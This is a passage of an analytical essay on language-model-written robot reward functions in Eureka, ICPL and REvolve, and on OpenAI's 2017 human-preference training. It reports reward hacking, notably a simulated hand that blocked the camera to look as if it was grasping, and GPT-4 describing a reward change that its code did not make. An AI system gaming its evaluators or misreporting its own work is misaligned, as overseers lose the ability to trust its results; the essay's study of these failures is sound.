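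That remains unconfirmed. *Custom Link/DOF order*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the simulator sorting body parts alphabetically when it loads one type of file. The humanoid uses a different type, but the post is a good reason not to assume that joints keep the file's order. The layout does show that positions 54 and 55 are not feet.

The reward also has smaller errors. The penalty for joints at their limits misses the last joint, because the Python range `12:32` leaves out position 32. It also checks only the upper end of each joint's range, whereas the hand-written reward checks both. The penalty for turning fast applies above a reading of 1, but the simulator scales that reading first. With the fallback scale of 0.1 in Rofunc's copy, the threshold is 10 radians per second summed over three axes, or about one and a half full turns per second. GPT-4 wrote this term to discourage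 "spinning or hopping", but a robot can hop without spinning its torso.

### Why the video didn't give the errors away

After version 2, the reviewer confirmed that the legs were alternating, as GPT-4 had promised. But the bonus did not specifically reward alternation, since it rewards a constant difference at least as much as a changing one, and it may not even be computed from the legs. Alternation could have come from the speed reward, since stepping is a good way to move forward, or from the vertical-torso bonus, which lowers the reward for squat jumps if the robot leans during them. It could also have been luck, because Eureka trains each intermediate reward only once, and the same reward can produce different gaits in different runs.

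A video shows the combined effect of every reward term and of chance in training, so a reviewer who sees a fault in the movement can describe it but can't tell which line of code caused it. If the movement looks right, the reviewer credits every term, including those that are always zero. A faulty term is visible only if it distorts the movement, and in these functions the speed reward, several points per step in a fast run, can easily outweigh a leg bonus that never exceeds 2.

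The same goes for hopping, which both new terms in version 4 were supposed to discourage. One depends on two unidentified joints, and the other responds to violent turning. If the robot stopped hopping, it isn't clear that either term caused this.

Harmless errors can become harmful later. If someone retrains the robot, changes the weights or adapts the code to another machine, the reward still includes a bonus for holding two joints apart, and a different policy may learn to collect it. A reviewer would then see a strange posture in a robot whose reward everyone thought had already been checked.

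The automatic reflection might have exposed one of these errors. If the jump penalty was stuck at zero, its readings would have been flat, which is a symptom Eureka's prompt tells GPT-4 to look for, but the human-feedback mode had removed those readings. A system could supply both kinds of feedback, with the person describing the movement and the computer reporting which terms never change. Such a report would still miss a term that varies but measures the wrong joint.

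### Reading the code as a second kind of feedback

Only the fourth comment required more than watching the video, which fits badly with the aim of requiring no expertise. Its wording is colloquial, but to know it was needed, someone had to compare two Python functions and notice a missing block. GPT-4's closing summary of version 4 gives a small clue, since a low torso is no longer on its list of behaviours that the function discourages. But the summary is an unreliable guide, because the same reply describes an increase to a bonus that the code leaves unchanged.

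People miss different problems when they read code than when they watch video. A reader could see from the code that the penalty had been deleted, whether or not the robot waddled again. The duck walk was obvious on video, but few people would have predicted it from the code of version 2, where the line labelled as an upright torso looks entirely reasonable. The two meanings of "upright" became clear only when the robot moved in a deep squat.

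Reading the code does not guarantee finding every error either. The reviewer who spotted the missing penalty did not mention the missing height bonus, the unchanged multiplier, the joint positions or the shared jump penalty. A tool that highlights changed lines would have shown both deletions and made it obvious that the multiplier had not changed. It would not have highlighted the wrong positions in version 4, because they had been there since version 2. Finding them means looking up the layout. For the MuJoCo humanoid, GPT-4 received a table listing what many of the positions held. A similar table here, or named variables, would have removed most of the guesswork for GPT-4 and for anyone checking its work.

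### Twenty votes on two videos

Ma and colleagues tested the result by showing 20 students two videos in random order, one of a robot trained with the final reward from the dialogue and one of a robot trained with the best reward from the automatic search. The students had varying experience of reinforcement learning and had no part in the research. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with the dialogue's reward, and five preferred the other. The preferred robot was also about 26% slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53.

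If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The share of similar viewers who would prefer the critiqued robot could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. All 20 votes concern the same pair of videos, so they are fair evidence about these two robots but much weaker evidence about what would happen if another reviewer started a new dialogue.

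The vote shows that the comments supplied a preference missing from the task score $F$. The task's instruction asks for maximum speed, and the automatic search had found a faster robot that scored higher on $F$, but most viewers preferred the slower one.

It is unclear how much the human comments contributed to the viewers' preference. The two robots differ in speed as well as gait, and viewers might favour almost any slower, steadier runner. A fairer comparison would have given the automatic search an instruction that mentioned a natural, upright gait, or let GPT-4 revise its code four times without comments.

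Ma and colleagues also describe the critiqued robot's gait as safer and more stable. They call this a qualitative observation. They don't report how often either robot fell, how hard its feet struck the ground or how it coped with a push, though they could have measured all of these in the simulator.

The students also judged from video, which had guided most of the critique. The reviewer had spent the first three rounds removing whatever looked wrong, and the students were asked whether the result looked better. Neither the reviewer nor the 20 students could have seen a fault such as a joint under excessive load. The students' approval can confirm that the visible faults had become less objectionable, but it isn't an independent check for hidden ones. They approved the result of a reward function whose jump penalty used no information about the feet.

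## ICPL: choosing the best and worst video instead of describing the fault

Eureka's reviewer had to describe each fault in words. With In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), the reviewer only has to watch a set of videos and pick the best and the worst. Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Language to Rewards, first posted the method in 2024 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026. They recruited volunteers with no experience of the tasks as reviewers, whereas Xie and colleagues had done the reviewing themselves.

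### Six videos, five times

In each iteration, the language model writes six reward functions, and the system replaces any that will not run. The system then trains a policy with each one and records a video. The reviewer types the numbers of the best and worst videos, and the model writes six new reward functions. After five iterations, the reviewer compares the best video from each and picks one.

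Yu and colleagues measure the reviewer's effort in pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of $K$ videos takes $K-1$ comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes $K-2$. Over $N$ iterations, with $N-1$ more comparisons among the winners, the total is

$$Q = N(2K-3) + (N-1) = (K-1)\times 2\times N - 1$$

which is 49 for $K=6$ and $N=5$.

The model receives much less information than 49 comparisons could provide, because it is given only the two picks. There are 30 ways to choose a best and a worst from six videos, so each iteration conveys at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. Only the first four iterations lead to new rewards, so the total is less than 20 bits for the whole experiment.

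The system automatically gives the model the code of the best and worst rewards, along with a trace of each term's value during training. It also provides the earlier winners with their traces, and a second language model's summary of what changed from each winner to the next. The prompt labels the best reward "Good example" and the worst "Bad example", and includes an instruction to edit the good one but no reason for the reviewer's choice.

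The summary of changes could have revealed that GPT-4 had dropped the penalty in Eureka's dialogue. The final comparison lets the reviewer return to an earlier policy.

### Letting a task score choose

Before testing ICPL with people, Yu and colleagues used a task score to pick the best and worst policies, without showing the language model any scores. On nine simulated tasks, ICPL did about as well as Eureka's automatic search, which does show the model its scores. Three older methods that learn a reward from comparisons alone did worse than ICPL on all seven of the harder tasks, even with 15,000 comparisons. But those methods learn the reward from scratch, while ICPL's model is given the task description and the simulator's code.

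A more informative baseline has the model write 30 rewards with no feedback. The researchers also removed parts of the feedback one after another, with these results on four of the tasks (higher is better):

| Version | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ICPL | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |
| Without traces of earlier winners | 10.50 | 8.34 | 10.77 | 25.64 |
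| Also without the summary of changes | 10.53 | 9.42 | 11.63 | 23.74 |
| Also without the worst reward | 11.97 | 8.21 | 13.66 | 25.39 |
| No feedback | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |

The version that keeps only the best reward and its readings does about as well as full ICPL on three of these tasks. It does worse on the humanoid and on opening a cabinet, where it scores 0.51 compared with 1.00 for full ICPL. Results vary too much between repeats to rank the versions reliably, but there is little evidence in the table that picking the worst video helps.

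The no-feedback version removes the choices, the traces and the chance to revise all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choices alone contribute. A control in which the model revised a randomly chosen reward, using its trace, would have shown this.

### Letting volunteers choose

Seven volunteers took part, all students aged 19 to 30. Five worked on standard tasks and two on a new jumping task. Each experiment lasted two to three days, because a reviewer had to wait several hours for each set of policies to train. (*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CARD that revises reward code without retraining every time. That would shorten the wait, but it would also leave the reviewer with no new video to watch.)

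The researchers ran five experiments per task. They don't make clear whether one volunteer did all five or each did one. The gains in the table are relative to no feedback.

| Task | No feedback | Task score chooses | Volunteers choose | Gain with task score | Gain with volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.350 | 12.040 | 11.142 | 28.8% | 19.2% |
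| Shadow Hand | 9.476 | 13.231 | 10.740 | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Humanoid | 8.306 | 9.227 | 8.392 | 11.1% | 1.04% |
| Allegro Hand | 23.876 | 25.030 | 24.134 | 4.83% | 1.08% |

Yu and colleagues give the volunteers' average gain as 18.4%, although the five listed figures average 18.0%. The task score's average is 27.4%.

Both averages depend heavily on the quadcopter, a small drone that has to hover at a target. Its score is the negative of its distance from the target, so the 55.4% gain means that the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.018, a difference of about two centimetres if the simulator works in metres. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is 8.7% for volunteers and 21.1% for the task score.

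The scoring favours the runs without people. For those runs, each table entry is the highest score among all 150 policies trained in the five experiments, as the journal version acknowledges. The volunteers' entries include only policies they picked, and a policy they overlooked could have scored higher.

Some of the volunteers' gain may come from a newer language model writing better rewards. The volunteers worked with GPT-4o, but the no-feedback figures they are compared with are identical to those in the task-score experiments, which used GPT-4 from June 2023. Gains of about 1% are too small to credit to feedback, and the researchers say that volunteers beat the no-feedback version on only three of the five tasks.

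The Ant result is the most convincing. The volunteers' five experiments had a best score of 11.142 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so their average must have been above 10.4, which is higher than the best no-feedback experiment's 9.35. The quadcopter result is much less dependable. Its standard deviation was 0.29, so at least one of the five experiments ended more than half a unit farther from the target than the best one.

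### How much did the video leave out?

Volunteers did worse than the task score on four tasks. On three of them, the difference is smaller than one standard deviation of the task-score results, so it could be noise. The exception is the Shadow Hand, a robot hand that turns an object to match a target orientation.

The appendix describes what volunteers looked for. With the quadcopter, they checked whether it moved quickly and settled in place. With the running robots, they compared how long each took to cover the same distance and considered its posture. With the two hands, they couldn't measure the object's angle exactly, but they could watch how often the target shown in the video changed, which happened each time the hand reached it.

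In one humanoid experiment that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the first six policies had task scores of 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937, which the volunteer did not see. The volunteer ruled out the two lowest-scoring robots because they mostly spun, and correctly judged the next two to be slow. Of the two fastest, the volunteer picked the slower. The volunteer had been judging speed by how soon a robot left the picture, and these two ran in slightly different directions.

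In the fourth iteration, the volunteer again chose the second-best policy, which scored 6.363, over the best, which scored 6.813. Even so, the scores of the chosen policies rose from 4.521 to 6.983 over the experiment. The volunteer easily rejected bad runners but had trouble ranking good ones. Distance markings on the ground would probably have prevented the first mistake.

Missing information in the videos can't easily explain the Shadow Hand result, though. This task has the largest gap in scores, yet its score counts consecutive successes, which a viewer could roughly follow by watching the target change. Counting those changes across six videos may be tedious. The videos also show the policy at the end of training, whereas the task score is the best value at any point in training, averaged over many simulated robots. A volunteer could therefore judge a video correctly and still disagree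 with the score.

Some disagreements may also reflect different priorities. A volunteer may prefer a better-looking runner to a faster one, as most of the students who compared Eureka's two humanoids did.

The experiments produced the data needed to separate these explanations. With five tasks, five experiments per task and five iterations per experiment, there were 125 choices of a best policy, each with known task scores. Yu and colleagues say the volunteers' selections usually aligned closely with selections based on the task score, but they don't report a rate of agreement.

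### The task that volunteers never judged

Yu and colleagues left four of the nine standard tasks out of the human trials. Three were so easy that the model solved them without feedback. In the fourth, Anymal, a four-legged robot has to follow randomly chosen commands for its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. They dropped it because people could not easily tell from video whether the robot was following the commands.

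This is the study's clearest sign of an exploit that a reviewer could miss. If a policy learned to trot smoothly in a straight line whatever its command, the robot would look competent on video. The reviewer would have no reason to object, because the command is a set of numbers that never appears on screen. The task score would reflect this failure because it measures the gap between the commanded and actual speeds. When choices were based on that score, ICPL reached −0.007 on this task, compared with −0.016 without feedback, though both varied widely between repeats.

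The researchers based this exclusion on their own judgement and did not measure how often volunteers would have been wrong. The 18% average therefore covers only tasks that the researchers thought people could assess, which makes it weak evidence of how well people judge robots from video in general.

The hand tasks already display their target, and an arrow showing Anymal's commanded direction and speed might make that task possible to judge too. Without the arrow, ICPL would still require a reviewer who can't tell which videos are best and worst to choose them, and the model would then treat a guess as a good example. Yu and colleagues suggest combining human preferences with partial measurements for tasks like this.

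### A jump that left the ground

In the jumping task, the instruction was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", and there was no task score. The most common result was what the researchers call a leg-lift jump, in which the robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This counts as a jump because the robot leaves the ground, but people don't normally jump that way.

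In the first iteration of one trial, the volunteer chose a robot that seemed to be attempting a two-legged jump but never left the ground over one that did a leg-lift jump. A score based on height would have ranked the leg-lift jump higher. By the fifth and sixth iterations, the last two, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. The researchers found that rewards producing leg-lift jumps improved little in later iterations, so the volunteer was right to give up some height early on.

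They then showed 20 other volunteers two videos in random order, one from ICPL and one from the no-feedback version. Seventeen preferred ICPL's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, and the share of similar viewers who would agree is plausibly between 62% and 97%. As with Eureka's vote, the evidence comes from a single pair of videos, but the control was stronger here because a volunteer had picked the no-feedback video as the best result of five experiments, each with 36 rewards. ICPL's advantage therefore can't come just from having a person choose the final video.

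Yu and colleagues print the code for all six rewards from the successful trial, and each has the same four terms. They reward upward movement of the torso, staying in one place, low force on the feet, and knee and ankle readings that average close to zero. No term compares the left leg with the right or rewards a push from both. The last term doesn't reward bent knees either, since zero normally means a straight leg in robot models of this kind.

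The changes between versions were mostly to the terms' scaling. The reward for upward movement is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\max(\Delta z,\,0)}{T}\right)$$

where $\Delta z$ is how far the torso rises in one time step and $T$ sets how steeply the reward grows. The model lowered $T$ from 0.1 to 0.03. A torso that rises three centimetres in a step earns 1.35 under the first version and 2.72 under the last, while one that stays still earns 1 under both. Pushing off with both legs may be the best way to rise that fast, in which case the new scaling discourages the leg-lift jump indirectly. The two-legged jump could also have come from chance in training, with the volunteer selecting it when it appeared. Training several more policies with the final reward would show which explanation is right.

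The simulator description for this task also labels the first two of the robot's 21 joints as abdomen joints, so Eureka's bonus for "alternating legs" probably measured movement at the waist.

### A choice compared with a complaint

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) separates how positive or negative a comment is from which features of the situation it refers to. A choice between videos provides only the first kind of information. The volunteer who passed over the leg-lift jump knew what was wrong with it, but the model received two pieces of code without being told which of their many differences mattered.

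The humanoid running experiment shows how such guessing can go wrong. GPT-4o wrote three penalties, for high force, extreme joint positions and large actions, each with the form $\exp(-x/T)$, where $x$ is the quantity to be discouraged. The code subtracts these penalties from the reward, but each one shrinks as $x$ grows, so all three terms reward what they were meant to punish. The error persists through all five of the volunteer's chosen rewards. GPT-4o kept adjusting $T$ and at one point wrote that it had increased $T$ "to try to make it effective".

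Each of these terms is worth at most 0.02 per step, far less than the reward for speed, so they probably had no visible effect. A volunteer choosing between videos could not draw attention to them. A complaint about jerky movement might have led the model to check the penalty on large actions.

Studies that directly compare choosing between runs with describing a change in words disagree. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, point out that a choice between two runs gives at most one bit of information. In their system, a person watches a single run and asks for a change, such as moving farther from the stove. In a study with a real robot arm, people rated the results of this language feedback 23.9% higher than those of preference comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient.

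Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, found the reverse. Five participants asked a four-legged robot to move in, for example, a playful or nervous way. When they ranked four gaits proposed by a language model, they rated the outcome 5.5 out of 7 on average. When they corrected the model in words, they rated the outcome 4.2, barely above the 3.9 for its first attempt, and the corrections often did not improve the gait.

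The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Distance from a stove is easy to name, but few people have the words to say what would make a gait playful. Both systems also adjust a learned or fixed form of reward instead of having a language model rewrite free-form code, so neither result carries over directly to ICPL. The leg-lift jump is harder to describe than distance from a stove but easier than a playful gait. "Use both legs" would have described the fault, but a natural jump also involves timing and balance that a viewer may recognise without being able to explain.

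A choice also depends on the options. When Clark and colleagues had participants rank randomly generated gaits instead of the model's proposals, the rating dropped from 5.5 to 4.0. Yu and colleagues found that ICPL's results depended on how varied the first rewards were. If all six policies exploit the reward in the same way, the reviewer must still pick one as the best, and the model is then given its reward as the good example. Repeated choices can also favour a policy that only looks right on camera. A reviewer who can write a comment can reject all six and ask for something none of them does. Yu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers explain their choices in text, which would keep the comparison and add the reason for it.

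## REvolve: video comparisons and tick-box comments for driving, running and opening a door

In *REvolve*, a reviewer picks the better of two video clips, then comments by ticking boxes for what was good or bad in them. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) first tested this only on simulated driving, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the rewards. The 2025 conference version adds a humanoid that has to run and a robot hand that has to open a door.

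### Populations of rewards

In Eureka's human-feedback mode, each new reward replaces the last one. REvolve keeps a database of rewards, split into separate populations that evolve side by side. GPT-4 writes the first batch, the system trains a policy with each reward, and people rate the policies. Every later generation then goes through the same steps:

1. The system picks a population at random, favouring those with a high average rating, and draws one or two "parent" rewards from it, favouring the highly rated ones.
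2. GPT-4 either rewrites a single term of one parent (mutation) or combines the best terms of two (crossover).
3. The system trains a policy with the new reward, and people rate it.
4. The new reward joins the population only if its rating is at least the population's current average.

Rewards occasionally move from one population to another. Hazra and colleagues set the threshold at the average rating rather than the best so that each population stays varied. They argue that Eureka's automatic search, which builds only on the current best reward, can converge too early on one mediocre idea.

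The entry rule partly protects against relapses like the lost low-torso penalty in Eureka's dialogue. A mutation should change only one term, and if a rewrite brought back an old fault, the robot would have to win enough comparisons for the new reward to be admitted. But a reward that has lost a useful term is still admitted if the policy it produces looks good.

### From choices to ratings

Each clip lasts 30 to 40 seconds, and reviewers may declare a tie. REvolve turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess players use. Every policy starts at 1500. When policy $A$ meets policy $B$, the system first computes the result it would expect from their ratings, then moves $A$'s rating towards the actual result:

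$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between two newcomers, $E_A$ is 0.5, so the winner's rating rises to 1516 and the loser's falls to 1484. A policy rated 1600 gains about 8 points by beating one rated 1400, but loses 24 if the reviewer prefers the lower-rated one.

Ten people each judged 20 pairs in each of seven generations, for a total of 1,400 judgements. An ICPL experiment used 49 comparisons, so one mistaken judgement should affect REvolve's ratings much less.

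Elo is awkward for judging safety because every loss counts the same, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a car wins nine comparisons against policies rated 1500, then loses the tenth because it hits a parked van. It finishes at about 1599, well above where it started, and would have finished with the same rating if it had lost the tenth for taking a corner a little roughly.

### Results on the three tasks

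Hazra and colleagues also wrote a task score for each task and used it to select rewards in a second search, REvolve Auto. The table gives the result for the best reward from each search.

| Task | Measure | People select | Task score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Task score | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid running | Average speed | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Hand opening a door | Task score | 0.81 | 0.64 |

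Human feedback did better than the automatic search on all three tasks, which is surprising because the automatic search directly optimized the measure in the table. In ICPL, the task score usually did better than human feedback. REvolve's larger number of judgements and its ticked comments may explain some of the difference. Luck may also explain some of it, since each figure describes only the best reward from a search, and the 0.03 gap in driving is small.

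REvolve's rewards also beat expert-written ones. Its cars drove for longer per attempt, and its hand needed fewer steps to open the door. Compared with Eureka's car, REvolve's had no collisions, steered more smoothly, and kept its lane and handled turns better, according to the *REvolve* project page.

The search can stop early if a policy's score reaches that of human driving. In the final Elo ranking for driving, humans came first, and the policies from REvolve and REvolve Auto took the next two places. A high rank means people liked the driving in short clips, but it doesn't imply a low accident rate.

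Hazra and colleagues then reused the driving rewards in two new simulated environments, training again in each. One had lanes and a different landscape, and the other had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring. REvolve's reward beat the expert's in both. But attempts in the traffic environment lasted only about 135 of a possible 1,000 steps, so beating the expert's reward there did not require driving well.

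### One complaint, followed into the code

The paper shows one complaint about driving and the code that GPT-4 changed in response. GPT-4 received the reviewers' ticks as a list of positives (collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed, and the handling of intersections and turns) and a list of negatives (smooth steering).

GPT-4 went to the matching term, a "smooth driving bonus". Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a list of the car's steering actions, and $T$ a scale factor. GPT-4 squared the ratio inside the exponential:

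$$e^{-T\,(s/0.1)} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-T\,(s/0.1)^2}$$

Its stated reason was that squaring would forgive small corrections, punish erratic steering more and give the learning algorithm a sharper gradient. With $T = 1$, the bonus changes as follows:

| Spread of steering, s | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

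The first two parts of the reason are correct, but the third is true only in the middle of the range. A car that improves from 0.1 to 0.05 now gains 0.41 instead of 0.24, but a very jerky car that improves from 0.3 to 0.2 now gains 0.02 instead of 0.09. If the complaint was about a very jerky car, the edit made smoothness harder to learn.

The formula also measures the wrong thing, both before and after the edit, because a standard deviation ignores order. A car that turns the wheel slowly from left to right through a bend gets the same bonus as one that takes the same steering actions in random order. The paper's illustration of mutation contains a better measure, based on the difference between one steering action and the next.

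Hazra and colleagues don't report how the car drove after this edit, so we can't tell whether it fixed the problem behind the complaint. The edit may not have mattered much, because the best reward from the whole human-guided search uses the standard deviation without the square, which is the form GPT-4 had replaced here.

### A smoothness bonus that the cap cancels

That winning reward adds up a speed term worth up to 1.76, a lane term worth up to 1 and a smoothness term worth up to 0.5. A collision, or a speed below 4.5 metres per second, replaces the sum with a large penalty. The last line then limits the total to between −1 and 1. Anywhere in the target range of 9 to 10.5 metres per second, the speed term alone exceeds 1.5. The consequences, worked out from the printed code, are these:

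| Situation | Sum before the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9.75 m/s, centred, smooth | 3.26 | 1 |
| 9.75 m/s, half a metre off centre, jerky | 1.79 | 1 |
| 8 m/s, centred, smooth | 1.74 | 1 |
| 8 m/s, half a metre off centre, jerky | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Slower than 4.5 m/s | −10 | −1 |
| Collision | −100 | −1 |

At the target speed, a car gets the maximum reward however it steers, as long as it doesn't crash. The reward still indirectly encourages staying near the centre of the lane, because drifting leads to collisions. It doesn't encourage smoothness in the same way, yet the project page describes the car as smoother than Eureka's.

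Two explanations are plausible. The policy may have learned to steer steadily while it was still learning to reach the target speed, since the lane and smoothness terms count at other speeds. Or the policies may have differed by chance and the reviewers voted for a smooth one, as may have happened with ICPL's two-legged jump.

The limit probably came from the instructions to GPT-4. The printed prompts for the other two tasks suggest normalising the reward to a range such as −1 to 1, and the best driving reward from REvolve Auto has the same limit. That reward also contains the same smoothness line that GPT-4 set out to repair. If the rest of the criticised function was also similar, GPT-4 changed a term that, because of the limit, had no effect on the reward during most ordinary driving.

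The capped reward gives jerky steering full marks, so the steering counts as an exploit if it was bad enough to make the driving unacceptable, and as a matter of style if it only made the ride less pleasant. Smoothness recurs in REvolve's examples, as the subject of the printed complaint, the term changed in the illustration of mutation, and one of the advantages over Eureka. None of these examples shows a car that scored well without driving.

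### What a fixed list does to feedback

Tick-boxes help when ten people review the same policies, because everybody uses the same words and the system can pass their comments to GPT-4 without having to interpret each person's phrasing. Reviewers also don't need any skill at writing.

The aspects in the printed example mostly correspond to terms that these rewards already contain. REvolve Auto's best driving reward has terms for collisions, lane position, speed and smoothness, and only one of the example's five aspects, the handling of turns, lacks an obvious counterpart. Ticks like these are well suited to retuning a reward but poorly suited to telling GPT-4 that a term is missing, which the first comment on Eureka's humanoid did.

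Suppose a policy learned to circle the same block endlessly. The winning reward function would give it the full reward, because the code receives the car's coordinates but never uses them, and nothing else in it measures progress along a route. A reviewer who noticed could vote against the clip, which would lower the policy's rating. But none of the five aspects on the tick-box list covers failure to make progress. If the reviewer ticked only a minor complaint about steering, GPT-4 would treat steering as the problem and edit that term, even though the reviewer had voted against the clip for circling. A free-text box beside the list would avoid this with little extra effort.

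A tick-box comment loses detail even when the fault is on the list. *LORD*, another method for designing driving rewards with large models, observes that "drive safely" is too ambiguous a goal for them, while an undesired outcome like "collision" is concrete. "Smooth steering" falls between the two. A complaint about it could mean that the car wobbles on a straight road or that it jerks the wheel in a bend, and these faults call for different code.

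### What half a minute of driving leaves out

At its target speed, the car covers roughly 270 to 420 metres in a clip. That is enough to judge lane keeping and perhaps a turn or two, but a rare fault may well not occur. Some faults depend more on the surroundings than on chance, and these never appear on an empty road.

Waiting is the clearest case. The winning reward gives −1 for every step below 4.5 metres per second, about 16 kilometres per hour, and also −1 for a collision, because the limit turns both −10 and −100 into −1. If a collision ends the attempt, the car receives that −1 only once, while a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle receives −1 at every step. Waiting then scores better than crashing only if enough free driving follows to make up the loss, and behind a permanent obstacle the best policy would be to crash at once. That would be a true exploit, and a reviewer watching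 clips from a quiet road would not see it.

This may have contributed to the short attempts in the traffic environment, where cars have to slow down for one another. Another possible cause is that the winning reward has no term for the distance to the vehicle ahead, although REvolve Auto's reward has one. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the expert-written reward did even worse.

### Can people judge what they cannot specify?

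Hazra and colleagues argue that people should do the scoring. They cite Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can tell. Most drivers recognise good driving, for example, but few could write a formula for it. The researchers add that requiring a task score is circular, because anyone able to write a good one could probably write a good reward too.

The ranking of human driving above every trained policy fits this, but the comparison with REvolve Auto fits it less well. Tacit knowledge should matter most in driving and least in opening a door, where success is easy to see. But the advantage of human selection over the hand-written score was smallest in driving and much larger for the door. People also ranked the driving policy from the automatic search, which no reviewer had guided, among the top three, so the task score evidently captured much of what they liked. The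 table of task scores can't settle how much more the reviewers saw, because it doesn't measure anything the score leaves out.

The instructions for the running humanoid asked for movement that was "more human like", but the winning reward has no term for gait. It gives credit for speed, penalises an unhealthy torso height and subtracts a small "orientation penalty". If this robot ran more like a person, the reviewers had selected for that through their votes, and the judgements behind those votes don't appear in the code.

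The orientation penalty is also wrong. GPT-4 meant it to discourage unsteadiness, but the code takes the variance of the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation at a single moment. That variance is 0.19 for an upright torso facing forward and zero for one particular horizontal pose, which therefore receives no penalty. The door reward has a similar error, a "distance cost" that is largest when the palm is at the handle and shrinks as the hand moves away. Neither error did visible harm, because the orientation penalty is only about 0.01 per step, compared with a reward of 0.76 for running at 5.67 metres per second, and the bonus of 100 for opening the door is far larger than the distance cost.

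The project page argues that because REvolve's rewards are readable code, people can scrutinise them and adjust them to meet safety standards. That is an advantage over a learned reward model, and simple arithmetic is enough to find the cap in the driving reward. However, the reviewers' task was only to compare videos and tick boxes.

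## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object

REvolve's capped bonus and Eureka's misread joints were coding errors that reviewers couldn't see on screen. A video can also mislead reviewers about whether the robot did the task. In the best-known case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object "so that it only appeared to be grasping it", according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

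Little has been published about this case. OpenAI's announcement covers it in two sentences and a short animation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method but doesn't mention the grasping robot. Neither source explains how often the trick worked or how the researchers discovered it. A later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), describes the object as a ball and reports that reviewers sometimes believed the hand was holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour, adds that the reviewers saw the scene from only one angle.

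### Training on predicted approval

Reviewers compared two clips, each one or two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A neural network called the reward predictor then learned to give each moment a reward $\hat r$ that would explain the choices. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers the first is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}}$$

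where each sum covers all the moments in a clip. The policy trained on $\hat r$ while reviewers kept judging new clips. This usually worked well. On eight simulated robot tasks with known scores, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The policy was therefore learning to maximise the predictor's estimate of human approval. Suppose an attempt to grasp the ball succeeds with probability $q$, and reviewers mistake a hand in front of the ball for a grasp with probability $b$. Blocking the view earns more approval than trying to grasp whenever $b$ is greater than $q$. Early in training, $q$ is close to zero, so blocking the view could earn more approval even if reviewers are rarely fooled, and a policy that blocks the view gets no practice at grasping. This explanation is simplified, and OpenAI doesn't say when the behaviour appeared.

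The method's safeguards against bad feedback did not cover this kind of error. The predictor included a 10% chance that a reviewer answered at random, which accounts for occasional slips but not for an illusion that repeatedly misleads people in the same direction. A "can't tell" answer removed the comparison from the data, but reviewers give that answer only if they realise the view is inadequate. The system also prioritised clips on which several copies of the predictor gave different results. Once all the copies rewarded blocking the view, reviewers would probably have seen fewer clips of it.

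Continued feedback corrects some exploits. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes a policy for the video game Pong that hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. This happened when people stopped giving feedback early, and the predictor overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had judged. Further feedback would help there because anyone watching can see that the rally never ends, but further feedback from the same camera would only have reinforced the faked grasp.

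### What the white lines fixed

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A reviewer could then see that the hand was in front of the object and not around it. OpenAI says only that this addressed "this particular problem", and gives no figures for grasping before or after the change.

Someone had to notice the trick before anyone could add the lines as depth cues. The policy was still being trained on human approval, so it could be rewarded for any other pose that looked like a grasp. Depth cues show where a hand is but not whether its fingers are holding the ball firmly, so a hand that merely touched the ball might have passed.

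Adding cameras is a more general remedy. *MVR* (2026) computes rewards from videos taken from several viewpoints, partly to deal with blocked views. Liang and colleagues found that automated judges with a separate input for each camera could recover what a reduced view hid, but their verdicts also depended on which camera was the main one. Some faults, such as excessive grip force, may not be visible from any angle.

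In a simulator, a program can check directly whether the fingers are touching the ball. Christiano and colleagues, though, designed their method for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, and those goals often have no such check.

### What reviewers believe happened

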